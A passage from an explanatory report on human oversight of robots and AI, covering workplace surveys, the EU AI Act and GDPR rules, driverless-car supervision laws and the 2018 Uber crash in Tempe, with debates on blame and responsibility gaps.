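The average could hide a difference between people who control robots and people who work at a robot's pace. The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, shows roughly how many points each score changes when robot growth doubles.

| Workers | Meaningfulness | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Do not work with computers | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Work with computers | −0.3 | +0.1 |
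| No repetitive hand or arm movements | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Repetitive hand or arm movements | −0.3 | −0.6 |

People who worked with computers kept their autonomy, while people with repetitive tasks lost some of it, but all four groups lost about the same amount of meaningfulness. *Robots make your work less meaningful*, a summary for Brookings, describes the computer users as people who "likely control, program, or oversee" the robots. If that is right, someone who moves from operating a machine to supervising it can keep control over how she works and still feel that the work is less useful. Bankins and Formosa describe a similar experience among metro drivers who moved into managing driverless trains.

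The study does not separate people who supervise machines from other workers. The survey did not ask people whether they worked with robots, so a payroll clerk at a car plant counts as a computer user in an industry with many robots. An earlier version of the paper examined people whose pace of work depended on a machine, but the 2021 survey no longer included the question about pace, and the researchers removed that analysis.

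The 2021 answers also differ from the earlier ones in that robots appear to have increased workers' autonomy. Workers may have learned to benefit from the machines by then. But interviewers worked by telephone that year because of the pandemic, and 54% of the people they reached had higher education, compared with about 30% before. Those people may have had more freedom at work regardless of robots.

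*Just Another Cog in the Machine* (Nikolova, Lepinteur and Cnossen, 2023), a companion study, helps to explain the loss of meaning. It found that robots reduced manual work but did not replace it with anything more interesting. Workers' tasks became more routine and involved less challenging thinking and less human contact, with highly skilled people losing the most contact. Raconteur, a business magazine, reports from Nikolova's research that workers also came to understand less of the whole production process, which supervisors need to understand to notice when it is going wrong.

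### One robot, three jobs

Field studies cover far fewer people than surveys, but they let researchers see who does what with the machine. Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev describe a 2012 case study, by Barrett and colleagues, of a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to dispense drugs. The pharmacists liked the robot because medicines arrived faster and the pharmacists had more time to advise patients.

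The pharmacists' assistants had picked out the medicines themselves and taken pride in knowing where everything was. Now they loaded packets into the robot, which determined where each one went. They felt less skilled and had less freedom.

The pharmacy's technicians had once done much the same work as the assistants. But the robot often jammed, and only technicians were allowed to fix it, so they gained skill and status. Of the three groups, they came closest to overseeing the robot. The assistants often knew how to clear a jam too, but a rule kept them from doing it. The pharmacy could have changed that rule without changing the robot.

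An employer may leave such a rule alone because the robot is already doing well enough. Suppose a warehouse buys a robot to raise output by 15%, and it does. The manager could let the staff diagnose faults as well as load boxes, which might raise output further and would make the job more interesting. But that would take training and some bad weeks, and output has already reached the target. A temporary rule can then become permanent if nobody measures how bored the staff are.

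It is hard to tell how often this happens, because a company satisfied with its results has no reason to find out what a better design would have achieved. But there is some evidence that redesigning jobs helps. In interviews Anthropic held at 58 companies in 2026, people reported that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it.

### Engineers who write less code

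Many software engineers who now supervise AI agents were writing the code themselves a few years ago, so they can compare the two jobs. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One engineer estimated that at least 70% of their work was now reviewing and revising code instead of writing it.

They disagreed about whether this was a loss. One, who had programmed for 25 years, called it "the end of an era" and said feeling competent at programming was a core part of their job satisfaction. Another found that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling", and missed putting on music and building something alone. A third had expected to be scared or bored by now but was excited, saying "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code." Others missed being absorbed in writing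 code but thought getting more done was worth it.

These answers fit Mortimer's view that people's own commitments make work meaningful. The engineers shared an employer and a tool, but some were committed to the craft and others to what it produced. An engineer may learn which kind they are only after the craft is gone, as did the one who had expected to be bored.

Many engineers also had less contact with colleagues. One sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude instead of colleagues, and a senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked for help less often, even though they now got better answers. About half of those interviewed reported no change in how their team worked together.

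The engineers could choose what to hand over, an advantage few overseers have. They tended to keep the tasks that excited them and delegate the boring ones. On average, they said 44% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so they still did much of it themselves.

The survey was done in August 2025, and Anthropic's staff have since come to rely on agents much more, so engineers may have less chance to keep the tasks they like. The company interviewed the first 53 people who answered the survey, so people with strong feelings about Claude are probably overrepresented. The survey was not anonymous, and staff of a company that sells Claude might hesitate to complain about it, so their complaints are more believable than their praise.

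### Who gets the time that AI saves?

Whether supervising AI improves someone's working life also depends on what happens to the hours it frees. Anthropic's study of 58 companies, based on 66 anonymous interviews, offers evidence on this. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for their range, so the results are not estimates for the whole economy.

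Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% benefited employees directly and 1% gave them more rest. At one company, an executive found that staff would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week it saved walking their dogs.

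AI also created extra checking for people who had not asked for it. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents that heavy users send to colleagues, who must work out what they mean. One IT team received seven pages of instructions this way. This saves the sender time but leaves the recipients to oversee an AI that someone else is using.

Some managers used AI to watch their staff. Huxiu describes supervisors who received AI-written reports on workloads and error rates and immediately asked staff why they had slowed down. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, reports that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

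Other people gained a great deal. A quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed built software to monitor filtration rates, and learned from Claude that it was written in Python. One law firm had junior lawyers review AI-written drafts with senior lawyers so that the junior lawyers could still develop judgment.

### Six hours a week of minding AI

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time office workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who did most of their work on a computer. Those who used AI spent an average of 6.4 hours a week looking after AI tools, which the researchers call "botsitting". That was slightly more time than they spent using AI to produce work.

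Workers spent only part of this time on oversight. They spent 2.3 hours giving the tools background information, 2.2 hours checking their output, 1.7 hours fixing problems and 0.2 hours on other tasks such as switching between tools. The researchers rated fixing problems as 1.4 times as exhausting as a baseline, and checking output as 1.1 times. This suggests that checking tires people less than repairing what they find, though someone who checks carelessly would also find it easy.

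People who did a lot of AI supervision were 73% more likely to be looking for another job. The researchers adjusted for factors such as role, industry and how much people used AI, but supervising AI may not be why they wanted to leave. An employer that bought bad software and organised the work badly would give people more AI mistakes to fix and also more reasons to leave.

The Work AI Institute published the survey, and its sponsor is Glean, a company that sells workplace AI software, the Miami Herald reports. Glean also supplied data on how people use its product. The report attributes much of the wasted time to juggling disconnected tools that lack information about the company, a conclusion that suits Glean's business because it sells a single platform. Several of the authors are university researchers, and they publish their method, but the results depend on what they chose to count.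 For example, they report that 69% of AI users have passed on AI work they had not checked, did not understand or could not defend, but that figure includes people who only used an unapproved tool. The more relevant figure is that 41% sometimes delivered work they couldn't explain.

The survey's estimate of time saved also looks high. Workers thought AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. If that figure excludes the time they spent minding it, the net saving is 4.6 hours. U.S. Census Bureau figures are lower still. In *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of people who had used AI at work that week said it had saved them less than an hour, and another 31% said one to two hours. The Census Bureau surveyed workers of all kinds, while Hinds and colleagues surveyed only people who work mainly on computers, many of them at technology companies, so the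 results should differ somewhat.

Even so, 57% of the office workers wanted AI to automate more of their job than they expected it to. People who reported gains in both speed and quality spent 40% of their AI time supervising it, compared with 33% for people who reported neither. Some of this supervision is probably necessary for good results.

### The reverse centaur

The best-known name for the complaint about this kind of work is "reverse centaur," from the writer Cory Doctorow. Chess players call a person who plays with a computer's help a "centaur." A reverse centaur is a person who serves a machine that directs the work, as when cameras in a delivery van monitor the driver's eyes. Doctorow thinks workers mostly want to be centaurs, but employers mostly buy AI to turn them into reverse centaurs.

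The pharmacy assistants fit the description well. They had known where to put each medicine, and ended up feeding a robot that tracked this for them. The European study fits it partly. As robots spread, people with repetitive tasks lost autonomy and computer users did not, as Doctorow would predict. But the computer users also came to find their work less meaningful, so being in charge of the machine may not be enough to prevent a loss of meaning.

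Anthropic's engineers were mostly centaurs in 2025, since they decided what to delegate. The term applies less clearly to someone who now has six agents waiting for answers. She gave them their goals and can stop any of them, but her day is organized around their requests. The office survey is also some evidence against Doctorow's view, because people who felt like servants of a machine would be unlikely to ask for more of it. They may hope that better tools would need less supervision, or that they could keep the hours saved.

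Doctorow's complaint is mainly about people with little power at work, who are largely missing from the recent research on AI. Hinds and colleagues excluded manual and frontline workers, and press accounts of the robot operators in Manila quote the employer, not the operators. The 58-company interviews suggest that the complaint can apply to office workers too. An employee who uses Claude as she likes may still have to explain to her manager why an AI-written report shows that she has slowed down.

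## What does the law ask of human overseers?

The European Union's AI Act contains some of the most detailed legal rules on human oversight. The provider, which builds or markets an AI system, must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or employer, must choose overseers who can do the job. The Act's two main articles on oversight place no duty on the overseers personally.

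Both articles cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI in those products can also count as high-risk.

### What the provider must build in

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the provider must enable overseers to do:

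- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The first three items concern the overseer's understanding, and the last two concern their power to change the outcome. The provider must enable each one only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need less than a complicated one.

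The item on automation bias is the least demanding, because it requires overseers only to be aware of the bias, not to resist it. Skitka's students knew that their computer aid could be wrong, and they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. An on-screen warning might make overseers aware of the bias, but the provider would still have to meet the general requirement that people can oversee the system effectively.

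What counts as a safe state depends on what the system does. If a hiring program stops, the applications wait until someone reads them, but if a program that controls an insulin pump stops, the patient still needs insulin. The provider therefore has to design what happens after the system stops, as well as the stop button.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both confirm only one false match in a hundred. But if the camera image is blurred and the man in it looks like someone on the list, both checkers will often make the same mistake, and the second check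 will add much less.

EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### What the deployer must arrange

The deployer's main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hiring manager in the first section received scores only after the system had sent the rejections, so she would have had no real authority, even if her job description said she did.

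An overseer can also lack authority because of how an organisation sets up the review. The EDPS gives the example of England's exams regulator, Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. The EDPS adds that people with the power to override a system may be afraid to use it, because they could get in trouble if the system turns out to have been right. An employer that wants to give its overseers real authority may therefore have to protect those who overrule the system in good faith.

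Deployers must also watch the system as a whole. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

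Article 26 doesn't specify how many cases one person may review or how long each review should take. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The provider's instructions may therefore matter a great deal, because deployers must follow them. If an employer receives 300 applications a day and the instructions call for five minutes of review per application, the employer needs four people working eight-hour days to cover the 25 hours of review. If the instructions only call for a trained person to check each score, the employer could give all 300 to one person, who would have 96 seconds for each.

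### When these duties begin

Nobody has to comply with either article yet. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

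The lawmakers' reason was that technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. That is reasonable from the point of view of a provider that wants to know what "effectively overseen" means before it designs a product, but it does not protect people who are already being assessed with these systems.

Many systems will remain exempt after those dates, because the high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold later, so a company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 could sell the same program to new customers in 2030 without meeting Article 14. Companies update software often, so some will probably lose the exemption sooner than they expect. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August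 2030 in any case.

The omnibus also moved machinery, including robots, out of the main AI Act regime and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's separate machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. The list of articles these requirements must reflect includes Article 14 but not Article 26. So the maker of an automatic crane will probably have to design it for human oversight, while the port's duty to choose competent overseers with real authority will have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

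One duty related to oversight does apply now. From February 2025, providers and deployers of any AI system had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning knowledge of the systems they use. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### When a person's approval doesn't count

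Under Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit is a typical example. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

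Having an employee click "approve" at the end is not enough to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions. European data protection authorities addressed this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Spanish authority, the AEPD, summarizes the test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. It gives the example of an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, in which case the decision is still solely automated. To count as human involvement, oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

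The reasoning is that if a bank clerk is a token reviewer who would approve whatever the computer produced, every applicant would get the same answer without the clerk. Applicants therefore need the protection of Article 22 just as much as if the clerk had never been there.

It is harder to say how much influence is enough. The Dutch data protection authority held a public consultation on this, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), because nobody had fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. As with the permission requests that AI agents send, a high approval rate doesn't show whether the intervention was meaningful. A regulator would have to find out how long the reviewer spent on each case, what information they had apart from the score, and what happened when they disagreed with it.

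The EDPS suggests that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should, as a precaution, presume that the system is operating on its own and arrange effective oversight for it. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law, but an organisation that follows it is less likely to assume that a staff member's signature is an adequate safeguard.

### The SCHUFA ruling

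In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that a score can itself be the decision, even when another company uses it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after a lender received her score, and she asked SCHUFA about the score. According to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The German data protection authority refused to intervene, and she went to court.

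SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and the lender made the decision. The court disagreed, ruling that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and another company "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* reports that the court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, Article 22 would not have applied to the agency, and the lender would usually not have known how the agency produced the score.

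Oddly, the ruling makes an agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. Suppose one bank refuses everyone who scores below 60, while another looks at low scorers' accounts and income and lends to a third of them. The same score is probably a decision at the first bank and only one piece of evidence at the second. The court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and didn't need to, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

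The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. But the court did not ban credit scores, and it sent the case back to a German court to decide whether a German law on scoring provides a valid exception. The rules may change again, because EU lawmakers were still negotiating separate amendments to the GDPR when White & Case wrote about the AI omnibus.

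### Who has to watch a driverless car

Cars have their own product rules in the EU, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. National traffic law mostly decides what people must do while a car drives itself, and countries divide these duties differently.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats a vehicle as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The law therefore does not rely on sustained watching, which people do badly. Some cars will need a "user-in-charge", someone in the car who could drive it but isn't. This person doesn't commit a driving offence if the car breaks the speed limit while driving itself. They must take over when the car asks, and they become responsible as a driver once the time it gives them runs out. Where a journey has no user-in-charge, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must detect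 and respond to problems. Most of this still depends on detailed regulations, which the government planned to finish in the second half of 2027.

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automatic driving remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must respond when it signals a problem. If the vehicle stops and can't continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor assesses and decides whether to allow. The vehicle must not carry out any manoeuvre that would endanger people. American robotaxi companies say their cars already have this protection. It probably has the same weakness as in Austin, where the car needed help because it could not interpret the scene.

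The United States has no comparable national rules. In a February 2026 letter to Waymo, Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out that there is no federal limit on connection delays and that no federal or state law explicitly requires remote workers to be sober. Aircraft dispatchers, by contrast, belong to a regulated profession. Florida requires remote operators to have a driving licence and to be in the United States, and the letter describes it as the only state with the location requirement. The letter relies on a 2020 article for the state rules, so it may miss newer laws. It is also unclear whether a rule about "operators" covers an agent who only answers queries from a car. At the end of March, Senator Markey's office announced that he had asked the federal vehicle safety regulator to investigate and was preparing a bill on where these workers may be located, what qualifications they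 need and what companies must report.

| | Who must monitor | Who must intervene | Who is liable for injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, with a user-in-charge | Nobody in the car, while it drives itself | The user-in-charge, when the car asks | The insurer pays first and can then claim from whoever was at fault |
| Britain, without one | The licensed operator | The licensed operator | The insurer pays first, as above |
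| Germany | The technical supervisor, by responding to the vehicle's signals | The technical supervisor | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault; the supervisor if negligent |
| United States | No federal rule for remote workers | No federal rule for remote workers | Depends mainly on state law |

Under the British and German rules, an injured person can get compensation more easily because they don't have to prove that a remote worker was careless. The rules also give the person in the car or control room a narrower task than a general duty to be alert. Under German law, for example, a supervisor who ignored a signal would have failed in a specific duty, but a supervisor who missed a fault that the vehicle never reported probably would not have.

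### Green's case against oversight rules

Most of these rules assume that a suitable person can do what the law describes. Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, disputes this for government decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and a third group requires human involvement to be "meaningful".

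Green finds two flaws in this approach. The first is that people can't do what the policies require of them. An official who is free to overrule a risk score may rarely do so, or may do so in the wrong cases. Green and Chen's experiments suggest that efforts to make the involvement "meaningful", such as training officials or explaining the score to them, don't reliably solve the problem.

The second flaw follows from the first. If people wrongly believe that oversight works, requiring it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. A government might never let a program that often misjudges who is likely to commit a crime make decisions alone, but may consider the same program safe enough if an official signs each decision. When the program does harm, the agency can blame the official, and the company that sold it can say that the program only gave advice.

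The second claim is more important because it explains how an ineffective rule could make things worse, but it is also harder to prove. Researchers would need to show that governments adopted bad algorithms they would have rejected without a human reviewer. The first claim is too broad if it means that people can never do the job, since the call workers in Allegheny County often overrode wrong scores. But they had training, time and records that the score did not replace, and a law that only requires a human reviewer doesn't guarantee any of these.

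Green proposes to shift the burden of proof from the individual overseer to the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

For example, a benefits agency could give its reviewers 400 old cases for which it knows the right answer. Suppose the algorithm gets 20 of them wrong, and the reviewers correct 12 of those but wrongly change 10 of the 380 it got right. Errors fall only from 20 to 18, which is much weaker evidence that the reviewers help than the 60% of mistakes they caught. A difference of two cases could also easily be luck, so the agency would need a larger test. Article 14 itself does not require anyone to produce such figures.

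Green's proposal works less well where nobody can say what the right answer was. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant must weigh the defendant's freedom against the risk to others, and past cases don't show how much each should count. Public approval could help settle such questions of value, though a majority might approve a system that mainly harms other people. The proposal also covers only government agencies, while banks and employers make many of the decisions that Article 22 addresses.

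### What an appeal adds

Defenders of human review can reply that it is meant to give people a way to appeal as well as to reduce errors. If a computer refuses someone a loan or a benefit, they may want to explain facts that weren't in its data, and they need a person who can listen and change the decision. Even a reviewer who misses many mistakes gives them that chance.

Appeals also make the reviewer's task easier. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer who checks every refusal will find one mistake in every 20 cases, on average. If the reviewer sees only appeals, and half of the wrongly refused people appeal but only 5% of the others do, there will be 25 mistaken refusals and about 48 correct ones, so about one appeal in three should succeed. If both kinds of error matter equally, a reviewer who checks every refusal must be more than 19 times as likely to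 reverse a wrong refusal as a right one to do more good than harm. A reviewer who sees only appeals needs to be only about twice as likely. People who appeal may also bring useful evidence, such as a letter proving that they paid a debt.

This is a good argument for a right of appeal, but a weaker one for having an official approve every decision. It is compatible with Green's view, because an agency could test its algorithm in advance and hear appeals afterwards. In the example, half of the people the system wrongly refused never appeal, so appeals can't replace testing. Some may not know that a computer was involved, and others may not have time to argue or know what to argue about. OQ knew her score, but she had little chance of showing that SCHUFA had weighed something unfairly while it kept the factors and weights secret.

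## Who is answerable when a supervised system causes harm?

Laws can specify in advance who should watch a system and who should step in. If someone gets hurt anyway, investigators and courts have to work out who was at fault, and the easiest person to find is the one who was supposed to be watching. The best-documented case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

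### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber was testing a Volvo that it had fitted with its own driving software. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software and to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 that evening the car was doing about 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The table draws on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

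| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Kept looking down |
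| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Switched back to "other" and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

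The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had detected Herzberg early enough, but its design kept it from predicting her path correctly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

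Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, not if it would just make it less severe. When the pause began, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. At the braking force that police calculated for that car and road, it needed about 68 feet to stop. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so if the car had braked hard at that point, it might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

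Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and still prevent the crash.

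Accounts differ on what she was looking at. The NTSB concluded that it was her personal phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. She had earlier told investigators she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. If her lawyers were right, she was still not watching the road, but her employer's messages were part of the reason.

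### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came with a system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes automatically. Uber's software switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, re-enacted the crash with a dummy and found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed sharply.

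Until autumn 2017, Uber put a second employee in each car to take notes. It then had the driver take them on a tablet. Uber says cost played no part, though some staff heard that it wanted to spread labour costs over more miles, according to WIRED's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). Two operators Uber fired for taking photographs on their phones told the magazine they would not have done it with a colleague beside them.

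A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she had received a bonus for her work. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put the second operator back.

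When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and had installed a camera that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. Both safeguards were therefore possible, at least at the 25 mph to which Uber then limited its tests.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame when it names a probable cause, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

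### One conviction

Uber settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms within eleven days of the crash (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*), so no civil jury would compare Uber's fault with Vasquez's in a claim by the family.

The county's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the criminal case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She returned the case for further review, and the original county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

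Phoenix New Times reports that her lawyers argued in a motion that Uber had knowingly put the public and its operators at risk. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she had had "one job and one job only". Because she pleaded guilty, her account of the two phones and her lawyers' claims about Uber were never tested at trial.

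### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming this person protects the technology and the company behind it.

Vasquez fits the description of a moral crumple zone only in part. She had a brake pedal and enough time to use it, and she knew the rule against phones, so she deserved some blame. But she had no say over the pause in braking, the missing colleague or the unwatched recordings. The term still applies because she received nearly all the legal blame, although others had made her lapse more likely and more dangerous.

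The fit would be much closer if she had watched the road all evening and looked away for three seconds to log a fault on the tablet, as her job sometimes required. Herzberg could still have died, and the operator would have done nothing wrong. Passi and Singh have a similar worry about AI agents, whose users may remain formally accountable for the results while losing sight of how the agents reached them, even if they follow every instruction.

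### When nobody seems to blame

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine causes harm but no person meets the usual conditions for blame. People normally deserve blame only for what they could have foreseen and controlled. If a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, and its users may be unable to prevent it.

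Robert Sparrow (2007) asked who would be responsible if a weapon that chose its own targets bombed soldiers who had surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could act unexpectedly, and the officer who launched it did not pick the target. Punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because no one could fairly be held responsible for what they did.

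The Tempe crash left no gap in responsibility, because people had chosen the features that failed. Uber had trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so it had foreseen the danger that its software did not account for. A gap is more plausible when an AI agent invents its own way of doing a task. Even then, someone chose to release an unpredictable machine and chose what it could access, and we can blame them if those choices were reckless.

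Some harms will remain that nobody could reasonably have prevented, which leaves a responsibility gap. The victims still need compensation, and the law can require it without finding anyone at fault, as Germany does by making a vehicle's keeper liable.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) asked what kind of control would prevent such gaps. They called it meaningful human control, a term the campaign group Article 36 had introduced in 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), they built on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons.

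Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, where "the system" includes the people and organisation around the machine. Tracing requires that its actions lead back to at least one person who understood both the machine's capabilities and their own responsibility for it.

The relevant reason in Tempe was that a woman was in the road. Uber's software could not respond to it properly, so the company relied on Vasquez to do so. She could have, but tracking depends on how reliably the whole arrangement would respond. The arrangement failed that test even before she picked up a phone, because it needed a person to stay alert for hours, alone, beside a machine that usually drove well.

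The answer is less clear under tracing. Vasquez had three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and knew that she had to watch the road. She probably did not understand how easily her attention would fade, since the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk either. Uber's head of operations was also its safety manager but had no background in safety management. The manager who sent the warning email understood much of the danger but worked in another division. Each had some of the understanding that tracing requires, but it is hard to find one person who had both the understanding and the power to act on it.

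So Uber's test cars were not under meaningful human control, even though each had a human at the wheel. This is a finding about the arrangement and does not settle how much Vasquez was to blame. Liu and Xu add that meaningful human control still has no accepted definition, which makes the concept hard to use in law. A company might also try to pass the tracing test by having every operator sign a form saying they understand the system. The signature would identify someone to blame without showing that they did understand it.

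### A jury divides the fault

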